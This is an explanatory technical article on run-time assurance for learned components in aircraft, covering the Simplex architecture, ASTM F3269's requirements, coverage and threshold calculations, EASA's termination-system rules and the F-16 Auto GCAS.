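# Safety standards that let assured monitors carry unassured learned functions

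## Why learned components are hard to certify, and what a monitor adds

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping a machine safe while it operates. A monitor checks the machine's behaviour against safety limits, and when the machine nears a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function that keeps it in a safe state. Engineers developed the method for factory and aircraft control in the 1990s to replace or supplement the evidence they gather at design time. It matters more now because aircraft, cars and robots carry learned components, which are functions, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design.

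Developers of learned components mostly cannot supply the evidence that regulators expect of safety-critical software. Some standards still allow such a component if an assured monitor guards it. A monitor is assured when the evidence for it meets the rigour its hazards demand. The main examples are ASTM F3269 (unmanned aircraft), ISO 26262 (cars) and UL 4600 (driverless vehicles), which set different conditions. The common description of these standards, that they credit the architecture instead of verifying the learned component, is only partly true. The reasons start with what certification demands of an unguarded component.

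### From hazard to evidence

Aviation links assurance to the consequences of failure most explicitly. Safety engineers work out the worst that could happen if a function fails. Under DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, that outcome determines the design assurance level (DAL). Level A covers software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Level B covers failures that could seriously or fatally injure a few occupants, level C those that significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, level D those with minor effects, and level E those with none. The level sets the objectives for requirements, design, coding, traceability and verification, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. Cars have a similar scale, ASIL A to D, with D the strictest.

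At level A, the evidence links requirements to code and tests. For an autopilot that must hold its altitude within some tolerance, engineers break that requirement down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones about filters and timing, then into code, and they record each link. A detailed requirement that doesn't trace to a higher one may introduce a function nobody intended, so it needs its own safety assessment. Engineers also derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code is never run, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is dead. Engineers can trace the links from requirements to code to show that the software does everything it should, and from code back to requirements to show that it does nothing else.

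No step in this chain assigns software a failure probability. Probabilities appear one level up, where the FAA, the US aviation regulator, relates the severity of a system's failure to its acceptable probability in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The usual figure for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. The derivation assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each kill, so each gets a hundredth of the allowance.

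For software, though, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data, because its drafters found no method that gave trustworthy results; *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage. The standard relies on a rigorous development process instead. A component that cannot go through that process therefore has a serious problem, because the only alternative is to measure its failure rate, which nobody can do.

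### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network consists of a modest amount of ordinary code that multiplies and adds, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Engineers can trace the code to requirements without much trouble, but they can't trace the weights, because no engineer wrote a requirement for any one of them. Nor could a reviewer look at a weight and tell whether it was right. An engineer also learns little from measuring how much of the code the tests ran, because in a simple network a single input runs nearly all of it.

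The requirement at the top of the chain is missing too, because it is hard to write "there is a car in this image" as a requirement on pixels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the real specification of a learned component, and one that is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their two correct answers. Some learning algorithms do not behave that way. One system built to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. In the previous section's terms, this is an unintended function, and tracing could not have exposed it because no requirement or line of code mentioned snow.

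Mathematical proof can establish only limited properties of learned components, so engineers must rely mainly on testing. Formal methods can prove that a network's output will not change under some narrow class of disturbances, such as small changes to an image's pixels, but the National Academies found that these methods do not scale to large, deep networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that large general-purpose models also undermine engineers' usual reliance on explicit specifications, predictable interfaces and traceable execution. They add that even a proven property of a model has practical value only when someone has tied it to a requirement of the whole system.

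### A billion hours

Could a developer simply test for long enough? Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the answer at NASA's Langley Research Center. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in t hours is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

and the average wait for the first failure is 1/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour that wait is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would bring it down to 11.4 years. (Butler and Finelli's own table has figures ten times larger, because they allowed a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission and not over a single hour.)

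One failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour needs about three billion hours without a failure, which is the time t at which e^(−λt) falls to 0.05. The ten thousand copies would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, and the software could not change during that time.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached the same limit by another route. Start with no strong opinion about the failure rate, and observe t₀ hours without a failure. Bayes' rule then gives

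P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion requires a billion hours already completed without failure. Only strong prior grounds for confidence can improve this ratio. For conventional software, the chain of requirements, code and tests supplies those grounds.

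One of three obvious ways to shorten the wait is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach their target, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on all inputs at once.

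Another option is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli granted that this works for slow systems. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing needs only 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. This part of their argument is weaker now that cheap parallel computing lets thousands of simulators run at once. But simulated hours count as evidence only if the simulator reproduces the rare events that cause accidents, and the National Academies list the gap between simulation and reality among the main reasons learned components fail after deployment.

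The last option is to write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. That estimate depends on independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli observed that a more reassuring experiment would not have settled much, because joint failures at the rates that matter are too rare for any feasible test to detect.

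### The Simplex architecture

Voting has another drawback, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, called the upgrade paradox. If engineers improve one of three voting computers, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they improve two, a bug in the new software brings down the system. The paper was about factories, where managers turned down better control software because they feared a shutdown. The paper's solution, the Simplex architecture, does not treat the versions as equals.

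Simplex has a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that is, and a switch between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They run the fast one inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange items but never add, delete or alter them. The wrapper checks that the result is in order, which takes little time, and a timer limits the wait. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

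Controlling a physical machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is right. However, one can predict the state it leads to. The simple controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe. The machine starts inside this region, and at each step the switch checks whether the next command would keep it there. If so, the command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the machine is still inside the region. The machine therefore never leaves it. This argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, so the pattern suits neural networks well.

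The switch has to allow for the car's stopping distance and for what the car might do between checks. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance to an obstacle ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, and if the learned driver might accelerate at 3 m/s² in that interval, the total comes to a little over 43 metres. The handover has to happen at the first check that finds the obstacle within that distance, because waiting until it is within 40 metres could leave too little room to stop, even with perfect brakes.

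Sha and his colleagues demonstrated an early version on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and control never got worse than the original. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. In a 2001 paper, Sha summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Foo's slides on that paper, such a system's reliability comes from the simple core that secures the critical functions, not from the degree of diversity between versions.

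Aircraft already used a similar arrangement. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. He also describes a flight guidance system, too complex to certify above level C, that steers a level A autopilot. This is architectural credit, a reduction in the evidence required for one component because another guards against its failures. It did not involve machine learning. The credit was partial, since the guidance system still had to meet level C.

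The simple controller still has to work despite every fault the design allows for. Sha adds that this controller must always run on time, and that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it or the switch. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the aviation standard back to Simplex. Under that standard, the monitor and fallback must meet the assurance level that the guarded function would otherwise have needed.

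The pattern has two difficulties, timing and perception. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) reports that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for bringing a straying machine back on course. An assured instrument can easily check an altitude limit, but a monitor that has to recognise fog or a pedestrian may need a learned component itself, and the National Academies warn that errors in that component then threaten the safety of the whole system.

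### Splitting the number

The appeal of a monitor goes beyond the proof about recoverable regions, which few real systems satisfy completely. It also offers a way around the billion hours:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − monitor effectiveness)

Monitor effectiveness is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor averts. Suppose a learned controller gets a drone into a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor, with its recovery function, averts all but one in 100,000 of these. The accident rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This meets the target for catastrophic failures, which the controller alone would miss by a factor of 100,000.

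Measuring the two factors separately takes about 105,000 hours, compared with three billion for testing the drone as a single unit. The first factor is how often dangerous situations arise. About 100,000 flight hours should produce ten of them, enough for a rough estimate, and a hundred drones could fly those hours in six weeks. The second is how often the monitor misses a dangerous situation, which engineers can test in simulation. If the monitor handles 300,000 staged situations without a miss, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 100,000. At a minute each, those simulations take 5,000 hours.

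The saving depends on the unstated assumption that the two factors can be measured separately. The formula is exact as long as "effectiveness" refers to the dangerous situations that this particular controller gets into. Engineers who stage their own situations will get the same figure only if those situations are as hard for the monitor as the ones the controller gets into. A condition that impairs both the learned component and the monitor, as fog may, is enough to make the figures differ.

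Butler and Finelli calculated how large the same error could be for their voting programs. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than three hundred times too low. With a monitor, the error can also grow after the measurements are done, because retraining changes which dangerous situations arise as well as how many. In one simulated car, the monitor caught a smaller share of these situations as the driver improved.

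## ASTM F3269: run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft

ASTM F3269 sets out the Simplex pattern as numbered requirements for drones. ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards for many industries, wrote it for manufacturers who want to fly a function that could not pass DO-178C. Every mandatory requirement concerns the assured components that guard this function or the system around them, and none calls for evidence about the learned component. The mandatory text therefore closely fits the common description of these standards, which is that they credit the architecture instead. This saves manufacturers less work than it seems to, because the guards must meet the level of rigour that the learned component does not.

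### Two editions and a wider definition

ASTM's committee on drones approved the nine-page first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), in September 2017. A working group led by George Wilber of Boeing then rewrote it with help from the FAA, the German Aerospace Center and several universities and companies. The committee approved the 21-page revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), in July 2021. The revision also covers some uses on crewed aircraft and in ground systems. ASTM (2026) still listed it as the edition in force in May 2026.

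The standard calls the guarded function the "complex function", a term the 2021 revision redefined. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, includes the old definition. In 2017 a complex function was software whose effect on the drone was hard to predict, for reasons that included machine learning, gusts and imprecise sensors. Since 2021 it has been any function, in software or hardware, that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance. A learned component meets both definitions. Because the test is now whether evidence of assurance is missing, a "complex" function can be quite simple. A car part with years of good service counts as complex if its maker won't release the source code. An appendix on avoiding collisions with the ground even treats the human pilot as the unassured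 function, since a licence does not rule out disorientation.

In ASTM standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. To comply, a designer turns the "shall" statements into requirements in the aircraft's own specification and then verifies the aircraft against that specification.

### From the sensors to the motors

Sensor data first reach the input manager, which must discard or flag unassured data that are malformed or out of range (requirement IM-002). It must also check all data for dynamic consistency (IM-003) by comparing independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. If satellite positioning puts the drone 50 metres east of where it was a second ago while the accelerometers show it hovering, at least one is wrong. The input manager also reports the accuracy, update rate and latency of the data it passes on (IM-006).

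After these checks, the standard treats the data as assured. This is its largest assumption, because the checks catch broken data much better than plausible data that is wrong. For example, if a learned vision system misses a wire and reports no obstacle ahead, the report is still well formed and consistent with the drone's motion. ASTM suggests voting among redundant measurements and combining several poor sensors into a better one. These methods help only to the extent that the sensors fail independently, the same assumption that failed for voting among program versions.

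The complex function sends its output to the switch. If the monitor inspects that output directly, the published version routes a copy to it through the input manager, which gives the monitor some protection from malformed output. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues described, the copy went straight to the monitor, and the working group was debating whether to reroute it. The complex function is the only one of the five parts without a list of numbered requirements.

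The safety monitor may observe the complex function's output, the switch's output, the behaviour of the "larger system", or any combination of these (SM-003). The larger system is whatever the designer wants to keep safe, usually the aircraft but possibly just its engine. The monitor must detect behaviour indicating that the larger system will leave its safe state (SM-004), and then activate a suitable recovery function (SM-005). A monitor with several recovery functions needs a priority order for choosing among them (SM-007). If there are several monitors, an arbitrator must resolve conflicts between them (SM-008) so that the switch receives only one instruction.

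ASTM requires a "shall" statement to include enough detail to define compliance, such as threshold values or test methods. SM-004 includes neither, and it sets no limit on the share of dangerous situations that the monitor may miss. The designer must therefore get a figure for monitor effectiveness from the safety assessment or do without one. The standard is more explicit about false alarms and recommends writing an acceptable rate into the aircraft's specification.

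The switch is deliberately simple. It is controlled only by the monitor (RS-001), passes on only the selected function's output (RS-002), and always has exactly one source (RS-003). A system-level requirement also requires the designer to prevent harmful transients during a handover (RTAS-004). Such a transient could occur if a learned controller had banked the aircraft steeply just before a recovery function designed for level flight took over.

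The recovery function may use only assured data from the input manager (RF-001). Its output must be available the moment the monitor selects it (RF-002), and it must keep the system within its limits (RF-005). RF-003 is listed as a requirement, but it states only that the function "should" notify the monitor when it cannot work. On its own, that wording would allow a monitor to select a jammed parachute. RTAS-009 largely prevents this by requiring the designer to detect and handle failures of the assured components. The 2017 edition also advised designers to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable. The main text of the 2021 edition omits this advice, although simplicity made the fallback verifiable in Simplex.

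### Bounds, thresholds and four scenarios

The standard uses two nested limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, encloses the conditions in which the larger system is safe. Crossing the bounds counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if nobody is hurt. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor hands control to a recovery function. The system is in its nominal region inside the threshold and in its recovery region between the threshold and the bounds.

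ASTM describes four scenarios, all of which begin with the complex function in control inside the threshold. For a drone that must stay inside a fence drawn on a map, they look like this:

- a) The drone never reaches the threshold, and the learned component keeps control.
- b) The drone crosses the threshold, a recovery function turns it back, and the learned component resumes control.
- c) The drone crosses the threshold and the recovery function stops it before the fence but cannot return it to the nominal region, or the learned component keeps issuing unacceptable commands. The recovery function stays in control.
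- d) The drone crosses the threshold, the recovery function cannot hold it, and it crosses the fence. The system has failed.

The standard classifies scenario c as safe operation. A drone hovering beside a fence is safe only while its battery lasts, so the designer needs a further recovery function, such as landing. SM-006 requires the monitor to support switching from one recovery function to another. Scenario d can occur even when every part works as specified, for example when a gust stronger than the designer allowed for carries the drone across the fence.

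Scenario b can repeat. If the learned component resumes control just inside the threshold and still steers in the same direction, it will soon cross the threshold again. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. The 2017 edition also treated repeated recoveries in a single mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not performing properly. The main text of the revision omits this, which is unfortunate because recoveries are very easy to count and are among the few kinds of evidence about the learned component that the architecture produces in service.

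### Which operating points are covered

A monitor and a recovery function each work only under certain conditions. RTA coverage is the standard's account of where both are available. The designer lists the operating points at which the aircraft is expected to fly, then works out where each recovery function can be relied on (the sets D_RF1, D_RF2 and so on) and where each monitor can be relied on to detect misbehaviour (D_M1, D_M2 and so on). Coverage is then

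D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where ∪ means "in either set" and ∩ means "in both". The designer has to calculate this set (RTAS-005) and make sure that the system operates only inside it (RTAS-006).

Take a drone that flies at heights up to 120 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s. It has two ways to recover and two monitors, both of which check whether it has left its planned path:

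| Function | Heights at which it works | Speeds at which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery by braking to a hover | 0–120 m | up to 12 m/s |
| Recovery by parachute | 40–120 m | up to 20 m/s |
| Monitor using a downward camera | 0–80 m | up to 20 m/s |
| Monitor using satellite positioning | 70–120 m | up to 20 m/s |

Together, the two monitors cover the whole chart of height against speed, but the recovery functions leave one corner uncovered. Below 40 metres and above 12 m/s, the drone is too fast to brake reliably and too low for the parachute. Coverage is therefore 87% of the chart's area. The designer could satisfy RTAS-006 by limiting the drone to 12 m/s below 40 metres. An assured component would have to enforce that limit, since otherwise compliance would depend on the learned component.

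Suppose the designer connects the camera monitor only to the brakes and the satellite monitor only to the parachute. At 50 metres and 15 m/s, the camera monitor and the parachute both work, so the formula counts the point as covered. But the camera monitor triggers the brakes, which nobody has shown to work at that speed, and the satellite monitor, which could release the parachute, is unreliable at that height. The same problem occurs throughout the band between 40 and 70 metres at speeds above 12 m/s. Coverage falls from 87% to 77% if a point counts only when a working monitor is connected to a response that works there.

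The formula therefore does not ensure that the monitor at a given point triggers a recovery that works from there. Other parts of the standard do rule out the faulty design. SM-005 calls for a "suitable" recovery function that keeps the system within its bounds, and RTAS-008 requires a threshold at which such a function takes over. Nagarajan and colleagues also stated the condition more strictly than the formula does. In their version, each operating point needs a monitor that can both detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function. As a formula, this would be

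D_matched = the union of (D_RFi ∩ D_Mj) over every pair in which monitor j can trigger recovery function i

If every monitor can trigger every recovery function, this gives the same set as ASTM's formula. For other designs, ASTM's formula gives too large a set. To meet the condition, the drone above needs only an arbitrator that receives both alarms, checks height and speed, and picks a recovery that works at those values.

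Matched coverage may still not protect the aircraft throughout a flight. The formula treats misbehaviour as a single thing, so a monitor for overheating motors could count as filling a gap in the coverage of a monitor for straying off course. The designer also chooses the dimensions, and a chart of height against speed won't show a gap that appears only in strong wind. ASTM notes that coverage can consist of disconnected sets. The aircraft could not fly from one set to another without passing through conditions where it has no working guard, so the designer would have to confine each flight to one set.

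Coverage at the aircraft's current point also doesn't guarantee coverage a moment later. A drone at 41 metres is just high enough for its parachute to work. If it is falling at 5 m/s and the parachute takes 0.6 seconds to fire, the drone will be at 38 metres by then, which is too low.

### Setting the threshold

RTAS-003 requires the designer to quantify delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and to address their effects. The 2017 edition, as ASTM records it, divided the response time into three parts: input delay in the sensors and input manager, decision delay in the monitor and switch, and the delay before the recovery function starts to manoeuvre the aircraft. The response time plus the duration of the manoeuvre is the recovery time, which determines how far inside the bounds the threshold must lie.

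Consider a drone that flies towards a boundary at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its sensors and input manager take 0.3 seconds, its monitor and switch 0.1, and its motors 0.2 to begin braking, for a total delay of 0.6 seconds. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.6 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 12 m + 50 m = 62 m

The recovery takes 5.6 seconds, including five seconds of braking. The threshold has to be at least 62 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for errors in position, speed and braking.

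The margin matters because the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that the drone holds a steady speed during the delay, while the learned component is still in control. If that component accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.6 seconds, the drone needs almost 72 metres to stop, which uses up a 10-metre margin. If the speed stays constant but a heavy load reduces braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 79 metres. With the threshold at 72 metres, it crosses the boundary at about 6 m/s (scenario d).

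A larger margin leaves the learned component less room to operate. In a field 300 metres square, a fixed threshold 62 metres inside each edge leaves it about a third of the area. The standard therefore allows thresholds that change during flight. At 10 m/s the same drone needs only 18.5 metres, so a monitor that recalculates the distance can let it fly much closer to the edge at low speed. ASTM warns that these changing thresholds may be imprecise and may need their own safety margin.

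### Why the monitor inherits the assurance level

The designer bases the rigour for the assured components on the hazard that a failure of the complex function would create. In the worst case, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, the complex function would have needed level A, so the components that guard it need level A too. The published text is slightly looser. It recommends the link to the complex function's hazard, but the corresponding requirement, RTAS-001, refers only to the level in the aircraft's specification.

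Because the complex function is unassured, nobody has a defensible figure for how often it will misbehave, so the designer has to assume that it will. When it does, only the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the input manager can prevent an accident. Their failure would then have the same consequence as an unguarded failure of the complex function, so they need the same assurance level that the complex function would need if it were unguarded.

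So the rule saves work by moving the burden of evidence to something easier to verify, without reducing the level of rigour. A recovery function may perform worse than the complex function, but it has to keep the aircraft safe throughout the range in which the complex function operates. Braking to a hover, for example, may take a few hundred lines of code, each with a clear requirement behind it, whereas a learned navigator lacks such requirements. Nagarajan and colleagues draw on earlier work by Loyd Hook and others, who argued that a designer need not treat the complex function as a black box and can claim partial credit for any assurance work already done on it.

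The rule also makes it very hard to use a learned component as a monitor. The monitor would need assurance evidence, and learned functions are monitored because they lack it. A learned component can otherwise only supply unassured data through the input manager, with the weakness described above. F3269 therefore suits hazards that simple instruments can measure, such as height, speed and distance to a boundary.

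The safety argument depends on the guards, so in principle developers can change the complex function without re-examining that argument. ASTM says the 2021 edition allows upgrades after certification with few changes to the approval, and Nagarajan and colleagues call this a stated goal of the revision. For learned components, which developers retrain often, this may matter more than the original saving.

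How far the promise holds depends on how the designer built the guards. A threshold that allows for the fastest acceleration the motors can produce stays valid for any retrained network, but one based on the fastest acceleration seen in tests of the old network may not. A monitor that checks the complex function's output directly may also miss faults after an upgrade, because it has to detect misbehaviour and a new network may misbehave differently. F3269 has no numbered requirement to repeat any of this analysis after an upgrade, so the authority and the manufacturer would have to agree on what to recheck.

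### The appendix examples

The appendices apply the pattern to very different aircraft. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed a machine-learning autopilot for small aeroplanes. It keeps learning to fly better during flight, so tests before take-off cannot cover the version that will be flying an hour later. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the assured components take over. As another layer of protection, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. Nagarajan and colleagues present the design as a way to give small aircraft safety-enhancing systems that they would otherwise lack because certification is difficult and costly.

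Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy supplied a case with a longer flying record. His experimental aircraft uses a controller designed around a mathematical model of the aircraft and a neural network that learns how the real aircraft differs from the model. A human safety pilot served as the recovery function for anything that went wrong, as is common in test flying.

These examples are hard to reconcile with the definitions. The standard requires a recovery function to be assured and allows a human to fill the role, but the appendix on ground collisions counts the pilot as unassured because pilots are sometimes disoriented or incapacitated. A pilot who backs up an assured recovery function, as in Vukas's autopilot, can only improve safety. A pilot who is the sole recovery function has to notice the problem and react within the time the threshold allows, and no DO-178C process can provide evidence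 that the pilot will do so.

The German Aerospace Center's example is ALAADy (Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery), a feasibility study for unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated land. The monitor compares the aircraft's position with a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, without examining the complex function's inner workings. If the aircraft crosses the geofence, the recovery function ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. The safe state is one in which the aircraft comes down where it will hit nobody, whether or not the aircraft survives.

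ALAADy also shows how the choice of operation can lower the required assurance level. It uses the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), which European authorities use to match their requirements to a drone's mission. A small aircraft poses a low risk while it stays over empty land. The geofence keeps it there, and so supports the low risk rating as well as containing the failure. The same approach could enforce limits on altitude, speed or flight time.

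### What the text leaves to the designer

F3269 recommends but does not require much of what makes the pattern trustworthy. The clearest example is partitioning, which prevents programs on a shared computer from overwriting each other's memory or using up each other's processing time. Without it, a fault in the learned component could freeze the monitor when it is needed. Sha made such protection a condition of Simplex, but ASTM says only that designers "should" use the concepts of partitioning and modularity. The standard's scope also excludes the integration of hardware and software, where this kind of interference arises.

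Other requirements partly compensate. A designer who develops the monitor to a high level under DO-178C must protect it from less assured software on the same computer, but that protection does not extend to shared sensors. F3269 allows the monitor and the complex function to read the same satellite receiver, and a plausible but wrong position would then cause errors in both. The standard mentions dissimilar methods and inputs only as something that several monitors "may" use.

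The designer also "should not" use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function, and should design, test and validate that function appropriately so that it performs as intended. This advice is sound because even a very good monitor cannot make up for a very poor function. If the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 100,000, a function that needs it to intervene every hour leads to an accident once in 100,000 hours. But the standard does not specify how to measure a poor function or limit how often the monitor may intervene, so a manufacturer could ignore the advice and still meet every numbered requirement.

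### Whether any authority has accepted it

ASTM said the 2017 edition was written to become "an acceptable, but not the only, means of compliance", meaning a method that an aviation authority recognises as satisfying one of its rules. The 2021 edition replaces that aim with the milder one of providing a way to accept functions that have been hard to certify. Neither the FAA nor EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, appears to have formally accepted F3269 as a means of compliance for any purpose. An authority may have agreed to its use in a particular project without making the agreement public.

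FAA staff helped write the standard, but formal acceptance is a separate step, which the FAA announces in public notices. In 2026, for example, it announced that it had accepted a set of ASTM standards for light-sport aircraft. A more promising route for F3269 is Part 108, a proposed FAA rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, manufacturers would show compliance using FAA-approved industry standards instead of traditional certification. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026 (DRONELIFE, 2026).

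In Europe, F3269 has reached the stage of formal assessment. EASA commissioned the SHEPHERD project to judge whether industry standards were technically adequate for its drone rules. Ducci (2024), in *SHEPHERD D4.3 Final Report*, lists F3269-21 among the 47 standards assessed. The project checked these standards against more than 550 requirements and found full coverage for 19% of the requirements, partial coverage for another 28%, and no matching standard for 43%. The findings do not bind EASA, which planned to use them as a starting point for its own documents.

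EASA has meanwhile given credit to a similar architecture without citing F3269. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022) concerns drones that might stray out of their permitted area. It accepts a flight termination system, which typically cuts the motors or releases a parachute, as long as this is segregated from the flight controls. For the low-risk operations it covers, the calculation is

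10⁻³ per hour (drone leaves its permitted area) × 10⁻² (termination fails) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

EASA gives both figures as rates per flight hour, but multiplying them makes sense only if the second is the probability that the system fails when needed. The result is ten thousand times less strict than the 10⁻⁹ that applies to catastrophic failures of large aircraft, so a simple guard can suffice.

The distance is calculated in the same way as for the threshold. EASA adds the distance the drone travels during a delay (it suggests three seconds) to the distance it travels after termination. At 20 m/s, the drone travels 60 metres during the delay. If it then falls from 120 metres, it travels about another 99 metres horizontally before it lands, ignoring air resistance, so the buffer has to be about 159 metres wide. The edge of the permitted area acts as the trigger threshold, and the far side of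 the buffer acts as the predefined bound.

EASA is stricter than F3269 about separation. An automatic termination system should get its position from a different system than the one the drone uses for normal flight. The two can use the same technology, so a second satellite receiver would qualify, even though jamming could disable both. Manufacturers complained during consultation that the draft did not define an "independent" termination system. EASA removed the word but kept the requirement for segregation.

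The tests give moderate support to the 10⁻² figure. The minimum programme has ten activations on the bench, ten on the ground and twenty in flight, all without a failure. Forty successes show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about 7% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300. EASA also asks for as many activations as the system will undergo in its whole life, including preflight checks, which could reach 300 within a year for a drone that flies most days. But the manufacturer may run these activations in rapid succession on a healthy drone. They show that the mechanism is durable, but are much weaker evidence that it will work after the fault that sent the drone off course.

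## Aircraft that have flown with a learned function behind a monitor

The first worked example in ASTM F3269, a system that stops pilots from flying into the ground, has been in service on fighter aircraft since 2014. Learned functions have a much shorter record. Collins Aerospace and Boeing put monitors around a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and since December 2022 the US Air Force has let learned agents fly a modified F-16. None of these projects led to civil certification of a learned function.

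### Auto GCAS and the unassured pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or fixate on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

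The system uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot can override it, and in ASTM's version of the design, the pilot regains control once the flight path clears nearby terrain.

The height at which it must act varies a great deal. Suppose an aircraft dives at 250 m/s, takes two seconds to roll level and start pulling, and then holds 5g at constant speed. The height it loses during the pull is

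(v² / g) × ln[(5 − cos γ) / 4]

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and γ is the dive angle. In a 20-degree dive this comes to 95 metres, and the two seconds before the pull cost another 170, for a total of about 265 metres. In a 45-degree dive the total is about 800 metres. A fixed trigger at 800 metres would interrupt every low-level flight, and one at 265 metres would be far too late for the steeper dive.

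Continuously recalculating the recovery therefore keeps false alarms low. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the first save, which came during a steep strafing attack, a split second before impact. Because the system waits so long, it has very little margin for error in the terrain map or the performance model.

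*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

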